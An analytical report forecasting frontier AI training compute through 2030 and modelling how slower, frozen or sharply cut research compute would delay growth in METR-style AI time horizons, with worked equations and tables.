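The report considers possible obstacles and finds none that would clearly stop the trend by then. The largest runs would need about 10 gigawatts of power, which only the biggest power plants can generate. Developers could spread a run over several sites, and add solar panels with batteries or gas generators that bypass the grid. Public text might run out before 2030, but developers could also train on images, video and AI-generated data. The leading cluster would cost around $200 billion, and in 2025 Epoch AI judged that existing spending plans supported the trend until 2028. The report names a change in investors'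 mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely reasons for slower growth. Heavy automation of AI research could speed up or slow down the trend.

Under this forecast, frontier training runs take up a growing share of the world's AI capacity. In 2025, one run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity while it ran. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and capacity grows 2.3-fold, as Epoch AI expected, that share reaches 37% by 2029 and 72% by 2030, leaving little for other companies or for customers. If capacity instead triples each year, as it did in 2025, the share in 2030 is a more manageable 19%. The trend can therefore plausibly last until 2030, but it can continue much beyond that only if chip production grows faster.

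### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) considers what happens when the budget for a single training system stops growing. He begins with the hardware behind frontier models:

| Year | Training system | FLOP per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10^18 | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
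| 2028, projected | – | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030, projected | – | – | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of AI training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a system rose 2.35-fold a year and performance per dollar about 1.4-fold. Nesov considers a $140 billion system borderline plausible for 2028, but he thinks nobody will pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI has passed major capability thresholds by then. If funding stops growing, compute will grow only as fast as performance per dollar, at 1.4-fold a year, which is between three and four times slower on a logarithmic scale. Computing power would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 at the earlier rate, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years at the slower rate, until about 2050.

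Nesov's long-term figure is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If performance per dollar kept growing at its recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, the increase would take 19 years instead of 22. If spending on the largest system kept growing at half its earlier pace (1.53-fold a year), the same increase would take about ten years.

Readers of the essay challenged the hardware rate. One expected chipmakers to cut their margins once demand grew more slowly, making systems cheaper. Nesov replied that this could happen only once, and that removing at most 60% of the cost would save under three years out of 22. Another reader forecast compute from the supply side. He expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and hardware to improve 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. By his estimate, growth would be 2.8 times slower than before, rather than 3.7 times.

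Growth in the world's total stock of compute would slow more gradually than growth in the largest training system. Suppose yearly purchases of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year for some time, then spending goes flat while each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before. If nobody retires old chips, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year of flat spending, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, with growth gradually approaching 1.5-fold a year. A company that uses the whole stock, by renting capacity across many sites, would be partly shielded from the slowdown for a few years.

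Epoch AI and Nesov disagree less than their headlines suggest. *AI in 2030* assumes that investment keeps growing, while Nesov asks what happens if it stops. Both allow for fast growth in compute until about 2028. They differ mainly on whether investors will fund the next increase after that, which depends on revenue.

### The record to November 2026

Spending in 2026 grew faster than Edelman and Ho had assumed, even before adjusting for lead times. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. It had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Internally, it forecast capacity in the low double digits for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, somewhat more slowly than before. Better chips would still make computing power grow much faster than that.

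Anthropic's compute spending grew faster as the year went on. Its compute costs in the first nine months were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329%. Subtracting the first-half figures implies that third-quarter costs were nearly five times those of a year earlier, compared with 3.8 times in the first half. The expensive short-term contracts probably account for part of this acceleration. Funding does not seem to have held Anthropic back so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

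The hyperscalers were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). That includes leases, power contracts and maintenance as well as chips, and it still did not buy enough compute to meet demand. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, which together had twice the computing power of those it shipped the quarter before.

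Shortages mainly raised prices and left demand unmet. Memory and power are plausible causes, since every AI chip needs both, but neither had stopped the expansion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in March 2026 that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the speed at which they can move data to and from memory, had grown 4.1-fold a year. Developers could still get large sites connected. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, which is at the lower end of Edelman and Ho's range. They had expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028.

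Other figures look less like continued acceleration. The computing power of chips sold grew about 6-fold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than that only because they have taken a larger share of the total. The largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly above Nesov's figure for 2026. If Hyperion is the largest site in January 2028, the computing power of the top site will have grown about 2.2-fold a year from November 2026, well below the 3.55-fold growth in his table. This suggests that larger single sites will contribute less to the growth of training compute, though that growth may not slow, because developers can combine several sites for one run.

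On balance, the record so far supports *AI in 2030* and is evidence against an early slowdown caused by lead times. It is too early to tell whether Nesov is right, because the slowdown he describes would start between 2027 and 2029. Much of the capacity that opened in 2026 also reflects decisions made in 2024 and 2025, so orders placed in 2026 and 2027 will be better evidence about 2028 and 2029.

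### A slowdown forecast from 2022

Forecasters have expected compute growth to slow soon before. Lohn and Musser's CSET paper *AI and Compute* (2022) started from a trend that OpenAI researchers had published in 2018. The compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 11-fold a year.

Lohn and Musser showed that nobody could sustain this rate. On trend, the largest model of late 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. By May 2023, the cost would have passed the roughly $13 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would have exceeded the GDP of the United States. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later. By the end of 2025, a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They also doubted that developers could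 coordinate enough chips, because the traffic between processors grows with the size of the model. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at most, and thought it might already have done so. They thought compute growth would probably "slow rather than end abruptly".

This was correct about the 3.4-month doubling time. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the old trend had continued, the largest run would have used nearly 1,000 times as much. But training compute still grew about 5-fold a year, so it did not slow in the way that mattered for AI progress. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 had in 2020. Lohn and Musser had expected researchers to turn from scaling to better algorithms and specialised applications, but developers kept scaling while they improved their algorithms.

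The main problem was the baseline, a 3.4-month doubling time based on a small number of record-setting models. GPT-3 already used less than a fifth of the compute that this trend predicted. A broader analysis by Epoch AI soon estimated that compute was doubling every six months, or growing 4-fold a year. Lohn and Musser identified a real limit, but costs would reach it much later if compute grew more slowly. If costs start at their best estimate for GPT-3, $4.6 million, and rise 3.5-fold a year, they reach the GDP of the United States in the early 2030s instead of 2026.

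They also underestimated how fast hardware would improve. The price of computation had been flat since 2017, and Nvidia's A100 offered only 5% more operations per dollar than the chip before it. The fastest improvement they considered was 1.41-fold a year, slightly below the 1.49-fold a year seen since 2023. The engineering obstacles also proved manageable. The largest system they described had 4,480 chips, and within three years developers were training models on about 100,000.

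Their estimates for individual models were more accurate. They expected a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 to need about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained later that year, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Nesov's estimate. The identity worked well when the inputs were sound, but extrapolating an unsustainable growth rate did not reveal when slower growth would end. Nesov uses a more realistic rate, so his forecast depends less on the baseline and more on his judgement of what investors will pay. He considered a $770 billion training system unaffordable in 2030 without a transformative commercial success. By September 2026, Anthropic had committed more than that to compute, though for many systems and over nearly two decades.

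## What slower compute growth does to the pace of progress

If a research budget grows more slowly, so does the compute it buys. How far this delays better models depends on how strongly capability responds to compute. Whitfill and colleagues proposed a model of that response in November 2025. It implies that if research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

### The two equations

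The first equation links capability to effective compute:

Y = F(A · C)

Y is the time horizon, A is software efficiency and C is training compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. At this stage, F could have almost any shape. Doubling A has the same effect on the horizon as doubling C.

The second equation describes algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency rises, and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, twice as many experiments bring twice as much improvement per year. If it is below 1, some of the extra experiments duplicate one another. The difficulty exponent β is easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth of software efficiency:

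growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

When β is positive, improvements get harder to find as A rises, so developers need more experiments to maintain the same percentage growth. If λ and β are both 1, a developer whose software has become twice as efficient needs twice the experiment compute to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

The economist Charles Jones used an equation of this kind in 1995 to model how research produces new ideas. In the version for AI, Whitfill and colleagues leave out research staff. They assume that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, though they accept that others may contest this. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without extra compute.

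### From compute growth to horizon growth

Growth here means the continuous rate, which has the convenient property that when two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Applied to the first equation, this gives

growth of Y = γ · (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute: the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one per cent and methods stay the same.

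The second equation determines how fast A grows. If E^λ rises faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up until the growing difficulty catches up with it. If E^λ rises more slowly, progress loses speed. In the long run the two rise together, so

growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

If final training runs and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total. The result is

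growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute

The rule works only if γ(1 + λ/β) is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from past trends. From 2018 to 2025, both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew nearly exponentially. If both growth rates were constant, γ must have been constant too, which is possible only if F is a power law.

Suppose a company's research compute has been growing 4-fold a year and slows to 2-fold. Its compute then takes two years to grow 4-fold, instead of one. The time horizon of its models also takes twice as long to double, 14 months instead of 7. Going from tasks of 16 hours to tasks of about half a working year, a 64-fold gain or six doublings, would take 84 months instead of 42.

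The full effect takes time to arrive because growth in software efficiency slows gradually. If λ is 1 and λ/β is 0.95, the doubling time in this example jumps from 7 months to about 9 as soon as compute growth slows. It reaches nearly 12 months after one year and nearly 13 after two. This lag shortens the wait for a 64-fold gain by about six months. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the lag in their forecasts because it fades quickly while compute is growing fast.

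A developer can also reduce the slowdown by keeping compute for its final training runs growing at the earlier rate. Suppose these runs use a tenth of research compute and keep growing 4-fold a year while the total only doubles. Horizon growth then falls by about 27% at first instead of 50%. But the final runs' share of research compute doubles every year, so it would reach 80% after three years and leave little for experiments.

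### What the Llama and Qwen models show

Whitfill and colleagues found nearly straight lines within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, as a constant γ predicts. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation within each family and benchmark.

The lines may have flattened at the top because Meta trained its Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a published scaling law to calculate the least compute a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss. With these adjusted figures, R² rose to 0.949.

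The estimate of γ is about 0.454. At that value, doubling training compute raises the time horizon by 37%, and multiplying it by ten makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute.

A separate estimate by Ho and Whitfill puts λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. The two numbers are enough to calculate the doubling time from compute growth alone:

| | Research compute grows 4× a year | Research compute grows 2× a year |
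|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 3.7× | 1.9× |
| Effective compute | 14.9× | 3.9× |
| Time horizon | 3.4× | 1.8× |
| Doubling time | About 7 months | About 14 months |

The 7-month figure matches METR's long-run trend, although neither estimate was fitted to match it. Both inputs are rough, so the agreement may be partly luck. The straight lines support only the first equation. They would look the same under any theory in which γ is constant, and they don't show how experiments improve software.

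### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 plan

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues needed a projection of research compute. They reconstructed OpenAI's past spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and took its future spending up to 2030 from an internal plan that The Information reported in September 2025. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to partly guess which chips OpenAI used and how heavily it used them. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018.

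In this scenario, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown delays the arrival of a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80% reliability. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as primarily illustrative.

Harder milestones slip further because more of the way to them lies after the slowdown. If progress becomes m times slower at some date, and a milestone would have arrived x years after that date on the old trend, then

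delay = (m − 1) · x

If progress runs at half speed after the change (m = 2), a milestone that was due one year after the change arrives one year late, and one that was due four years after arrives four years late. Milestones due before the change still arrive on time.

The 80% horizon reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon, so the slowdown delays it more. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post about METR's data, puts the gap between the two at around a year if the long-run trend continues. In the OpenAI forecast, that extra year of x increases the delay from four years to seven. This implies that m is about 4, meaning that progress after 2028 runs at roughly a quarter of its old speed. The figure is approximate because all the dates are rounded, but it is close to what Nesov expected if funding for the largest training systems stopped growing.

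### Diminishing returns and research staff

The flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen lines might also mean that γ falls as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by fitting a curve whose slope can change. This raised R² to 0.972, and the best fit had a falling γ.

A slowdown in compute growth delays progress much more if returns to compute are falling. If γ fell from 0.454 to 0.3, each doubling of the horizon would take 10 times as much effective compute instead of 4.6 times as much. In the OpenAI scenario, the one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two. The delays in the main forecast are therefore too short if returns are diminishing, and too long if they are increasing. The evidence for diminishing returns is weak, because it rests on a slight bend in data from two model families.

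Adding research staff makes the slowdown somewhat milder. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which software research combines experiment compute with labour, and labour has about two thirds of the weight. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing at its previous rate of 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%, and a 7-month doubling time becomes about 12.7 months instead of 14. The difference is small because labour helps only with algorithmic progress and cannot replace the compute in a final training run. A company that cuts its compute growth may also hire fewer people, which would bring the result back towards 50%. This version counts only human staff, not AI systems that do research.

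### The faster trend since 2024

The rule depends on the time horizon having grown at a constant rate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, already allowed that progress might have been faster than the seven-month trend since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and more long ones. They made the acceleration look larger:

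| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 barely differ because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The figures for later periods changed because the new tasks lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. In a separate note from the same month on the method's limits, METR (2026) puts the growth in time horizons at about six-fold in nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months.

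An 89-day doubling time is 2.2 times as fast as the long-run trend. If the rule held exactly, growth in research compute would have had to speed up by the same factor, from 4-fold a year to about 22-fold. The spending record shows no growth close to that rate. OpenAI's research compute grew about 2.7-fold in 2025, and with the estimates of γ and λ/β above, the time horizon of its best model should have grown 2.4-fold. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and its figures imply about six hours for GPT-5.2, released a year later, which is a nine-fold rise.

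Some of the acceleration could be measurement error. Lee warns that the latest jump, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, may be a statistical artefact, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the others.

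However, this noise is too small to bring the doubling time back to seven months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the doubling time since o1 would be under five months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

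Forecasters who relied on the long-run trend also did badly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already more than the seven-month trend implied. By early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks of her prediction.

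### Why progress sped up

One explanation, suggested in a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, is that progress sped up temporarily while the compute for reasoning training caught up with pretraining. If that catch-up ended soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. By February 2026, the boost already looked larger. Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon was about 15 months ahead of a trend that starts from o1 and doubles every seven months, though the bottom of its confidence interval was only 7 months ahead.

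The model handles this kind of boost poorly. In the earlier catch-up example, total training compute rises 1.8-fold, which at γ = 0.454 should raise the horizon by only about 30%. The rest of the gain would count as higher software efficiency, but the second equation has no term for a sudden jump in efficiency.

Help from AI systems with research may be another explanation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models on a version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and it attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI help with research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's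 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a steady trend with one jump, and that the clearer acceleration comes from unreleased models.

Experiments also use compute, so METR's finding about training compute does not settle whether compute matters less than the rule implies. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its more productive researchers more compute for experiments. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The spending figures partly fit his argument. Anthropic's research compute grew roughly 7-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it had grown 4-fold a year before that, its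 growth became about 1.4 times as fast. The rule would then explain a good part of the 1.9-fold acceleration, but not all.

The trend also depends on the type of task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates progress on real research work, especially at 80% reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

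Fitting a METR-style curve to these two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and both 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But if the gap between the two growth rates is real, Naam is right about 80% reliability, and the 50% horizon has grown faster than the seven-month trend even on real research tasks. In either case, the levels are far below METR's 16 hours.

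### GPT-5's training compute

The rule also assumes that final training runs use a constant share of research compute. GPT-5 was an exception, because its final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's while OpenAI's total research compute kept rising. Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on total research compute, partly because they expect estimates of it to be more accurate than estimates of training compute alone. GPT-5 therefore does not directly contradict the forecast, but the source of its gain is still an open question.

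Time Horizon 1.1 puts the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, a 61-fold rise in 29 months. At γ = 0.454, this would take about 8,600 times as much effective compute. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Nesov's estimate. Even if GPT-5 had used as much as Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list, training compute would have risen only 25-fold. Software efficiency would have to supply the remaining factor of about 340, or about 11-fold growth a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year, although their 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold includes 11.

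Alternatively, γ may have been higher than 0.454. If software efficiency did grow 3.5-fold a year, γ would have to be at least 0.66 to explain GPT-5's horizon. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could explain a higher γ, since GPT-4's horizon was near the start of that stretch and GPT-5's was well past the end. Above 30 minutes, further gains would again take more compute.

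These explanations lead to different forecasts. If software efficiency grew quickly for reasons unrelated to compute, a slowdown in compute would reduce progress less than the rule predicts. If γ was high only because models were in a range where gains came easily, progress would slow somewhat even if compute kept growing at its old rate.

### How to rerun the forecast

The record since 2024 undermines the model's assumption of a fixed ratio between horizon growth and compute growth. The model's basic structure is unaffected, since effective compute still depends on training compute and software efficiency, and experiments still need compute. The delay formula also still applies, because it depends only on how much progress slows and when.

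A new forecast therefore has to state how much of the recent pace depends on compute. At the reference rate, the time horizon doubles three times a year. The long-run rule accounts for about 1.7 of these doublings if research compute grows 4-fold a year. The other 1.3 are extra. If compute growth then falls to 2-fold a year, the result depends on what happens to the extra progress:

| Extra progress since 2024 | Doublings a year after the slowdown | Doubling time |
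|---|---|---|
| Continues regardless of compute | 2.1 | 5.6 months |
| Falls in proportion to compute growth | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Was temporary and has ended | 0.9 | 14 months |

All three count as slowdowns under the definitions used here, though the mildest barely does. The evidence does not clearly favour any one of them. The boost from reasoning training supports the temporary case, while METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that at least part of the extra progress will last.

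The start date and the compute path also need updating. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web app that converts any path of compute, in FLOP or 2025 dollars, into a path for the time horizon. A simple version of this calculation needs only the delay formula. The table below starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and assumes that research compute grows 4-fold a year until spending goes flat. After that, compute grows only as fast as performance per dollar, at 1.49-fold a year, and progress becomes about 3.5 times slower. The table counts a working month as 168 hours and a working year as 2,000 hours.

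| Doubling time before the slowdown | 50% horizon | No slowdown | Spending flat from 2029 | Spending flat from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | One month | Spring 2028 | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | One year | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 | Spring 2036 |
| 4 months | One month | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 |
| 4 months | One year | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The one-month horizon, which came four years late in the original forecast, now arrives on time in three of the four cases with flat spending and less than a year late in the other. OpenAI has raised its compute plans since September 2025, but most of the change comes from the starting point. By May 2026, models had already made much of the progress needed to reach that horizon, so less remained to be made after a slowdown. The one-year horizon could still be late, with delays ranging from zero to about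 six years.

The dates are less precise than they look. METR's 16 hours was a lower bound, and newer measurements may not be much more precise. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. The four-month rows also assume that the extra progress falls in proportion to compute growth. If that extra progress was temporary and ends before spending goes flat, those dates are too early.

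Even if all the extra progress has ended, the time horizon's growth would fall below 10% of the reference rate, the threshold for a stall, only if research compute grew less than about 1.3-fold a year. Better chips alone would increase compute 1.49-fold a year. In this model, flat spending therefore causes a slowdown but not a stall, as long as chips keep improving at their recent pace and γ does not fall much.

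## What happens if compute stops growing or is cut

Research compute could also stop growing, or shrink. Constant compute is a stricter limit than flat spending, because if performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49-fold a year, a company that holds its compute constant spends a third less each year.

If research compute stops growing, progress can still continue for decades as software efficiency adjusts to the pace of compute, but that adjustment is the only progress left. The proportional rule is no help here because it describes the long run, after the adjustment has finished, and so gives no growth in the time horizon.

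### Software progress on constant compute

In the ideas-production equation, software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiment compute is constant, only A changes. Each 1% rise in A then lowers the growth rate g by β%. Since A rises at the rate g, the growth rate itself falls at the rate βg:

dg/dt = −β · g²

If g₀ is the growth rate when compute freezes, the solution is

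g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

This is easy to check with the reciprocal, 1/g, which starts at 1/g₀ and rises by β every year. Because 1/g has no upper limit, progress keeps slowing, but g never reaches zero. This is the 1/t decay described among the four shapes, with τ = 1/(β · g₀).

Adding up the growth gives the total gain. If training compute is constant too, software efficiency is the only thing that raises the time horizon, and

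Y(t) / Y(0) = (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(γ/β)

This expression has no ceiling either. The same result follows from a more general condition for technologies that build on themselves, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. With all other inputs fixed, growth slows whenever a 1% rise in the level of technology raises the yearly improvement by less than 1%. In the equation here, the yearly improvement rises by (1 − β)%, so growth slows for any positive β. They call this case "fizzling out", though the technology keeps improving. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put the response well below 1%. Studies of past software and AI progress also put it below 1%, before counting the help that AI systems give to research.

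For a worked example, take the estimates of Whitfill and colleagues: g₀ = 1.265 a year, which is 3.5-fold growth, and γ = 0.454. They do not estimate β separately, so the value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Before the freeze, training compute grows 4-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.386, and the time horizon doubles about every 7 months. The freeze removes the 1.386 at once and leaves the 1.265, so the doubling time immediately rises to about 14 months. After that, software progress slows as well:

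| Years after the freeze | Doubling time, β = 0.5 | Total gain, β = 0.5 | Doubling time, β = 1 | Total gain, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 months | 1× | 14 months | 1× |
| 2 | 2.7 years | 2.1× | 4.3 years | 1.8× |
| 5 | 5.0 years | 3.7× | 8.8 years | 2.5× |
| 10 | 8.8 years | 6.1× | 16.5 years | 3.3× |

Each doubling time is how long a doubling would take if the pace at that date held. The pace keeps falling, so an actual doubling takes longer. At β = 0.5, the first takes 22 months rather than 14, and the second takes almost four more years. Each year of constant compute adds about nine months to the doubling time at β = 0.5 and about 18 months at β = 1.

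Over ten years, a 16-hour horizon grows to 98 hours, or about two and a half working weeks, if β = 0.5, and to 52 hours if β = 1. If it kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than 100,000-fold over the same decade.

The starting rate of software progress, g₀, affects the total gain over ten years but has little effect on the pace at the end of the decade. Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval for g₀ runs from 0.667 to 3.614. At β = 0.5, the total gain is 3.8-fold at the bottom of that range and 14-fold at the top, but the final doubling time is between 8 and 10 years at both ends. A company that starts with faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after enough time g is close to 1/(βt) whatever its starting value.

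The value of β is a bigger source of doubt. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that the returns to software research (roughly λ/β) are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If λ is 1, β is between about 0.3 and 2.5. The gain over a decade of constant compute then ranges from 12-fold at the lowest β to less than 2-fold at the highest.

The effect of a freeze also depends on when it starts. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. With one forecaster's settings, AI fully automates coding in 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031. By 2029, developers would already have most of the compute the milestone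 requires, and the effect of the missing experiments would take time to build up.

### Why a sudden cut needs a different model

Forecasters have also adapted the AI Futures Model to a harsher case, in which a company suddenly loses 90% of its research compute. They compare how long this company and one whose compute stays frozen at the original level take to get from the same starting capability to the same later one. The company with the cut takes about six times as long in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

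The calculation depends on how the model treats training compute. Many models of AI progress, including the original AI Futures Model, multiply software efficiency by the total training compute a company has used so far. This works well enough while everything grows smoothly, but it fails after a sudden cut, because losing chips takes away a company's ability to do new training but not the AI models it has already trained.

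Suppose a company's best model embodies 100 units of effective compute, and training adds 20 units a month. After a tenfold cut, training adds 2 units a month. A model based on stocks can represent this in two ways, and both are wrong:

- **Cut the stock.** The company's effective compute falls from 100 units to 10, as if it had to retrain its best model on the smaller budget. In reality it still has the model's weights, can keep training them and can use the model in research. This treatment overestimates the slowdown.
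- **Keep the stock.** The company still has its 100 units and adds to them slowly. But when researchers double software efficiency, the total jumps from 100 to 200, as if the new methods had improved training that finished years ago. This treatment underestimates the slowdown.

A better approach is to model training as a flow. A doubling of software efficiency then raises the monthly addition from 2 units to 4 and leaves the first 100 units unchanged. If Z is the effective compute that has gone into the best model, and T is the training compute that the company uses per year, then

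dZ/dt = A · T

and the rate of progress is

p = A · T / Z

A tenfold cut in T immediately lowers p tenfold. What happens next follows from how p changes over time:

dp/dt = p · (growth of A + growth of T − p)

If T is constant after the cut, p rises whenever it is below the growth rate of software efficiency. The cut also slows software research, but by less than tenfold, so p usually starts below that growth rate. As software improves, each month of training adds more relative to what the company already has, and progress regains some of its lost speed.

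### How much slower progress becomes

A short formula gives the eventual slowdown. Suppose compute falls by a factor of k, and research effort falls by a factor of r as a result. The company with less compute reaches a given capability, Z, later than the other company. It has had more time to improve its software by then, so its software efficiency at Z is higher than the other company's was at Z by some factor s.

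The slowdown N can now be calculated in two ways. From the equation for p, the poorer company progresses k times more slowly because it trains less, but s times faster because of its better software:

N = k / s

From the ideas-production equation, its software improves r times more slowly because of the weaker research effort, and s^β times more slowly again because further improvements are harder to find:

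N = r · s^β

Both must hold once the initial shock has faded. Setting them equal gives s = (k/r)^(1/(1+β)), and therefore

N = (r · k^β)^(1/(1+β))

With k = 10, r = 2.5 and β = 1, the company has twice the software efficiency at any given capability (s = 2). The first equation gives 10/2 = 5 and the second gives 2.5 × 2 = 5, so progress is five times slower.

The formula also gives sensible results in the extreme cases. If β is very large, software hardly improves whatever the company does, and the slowdown is the full factor of k. If β is close to zero, ideas do not get harder to find, and only the loss of research effort, r, matters. The formula holds even though software growth never settles at a constant rate when compute is constant. In the example, doubling A and stretching time fivefold turns the equations for the company with full compute into the equations for the company with a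 tenth of that compute.

The factor of five applies only once the initial shock has faded. The table follows both companies from the start, with β = 1, r = 2.5 and the long-run growth rates used for the freeze:

| Time to reach | Compute frozen | Compute cut tenfold, then frozen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× the starting horizon | 0.9 years | 5.6 years | 6.4 |
| 4× | 2.8 years | 15.5 years | 5.6 |
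| 8× | 6.8 years | 36 years | 5.3 |

A company whose compute is cut at first progresses ten times slower than one whose compute is frozen, and the ratio gradually falls towards five. It falls mostly because the frozen company slows a great deal. The rate of progress at the company with the cut rises from 10% of its earlier level to only about 11% after a year and a half, and then declines again.

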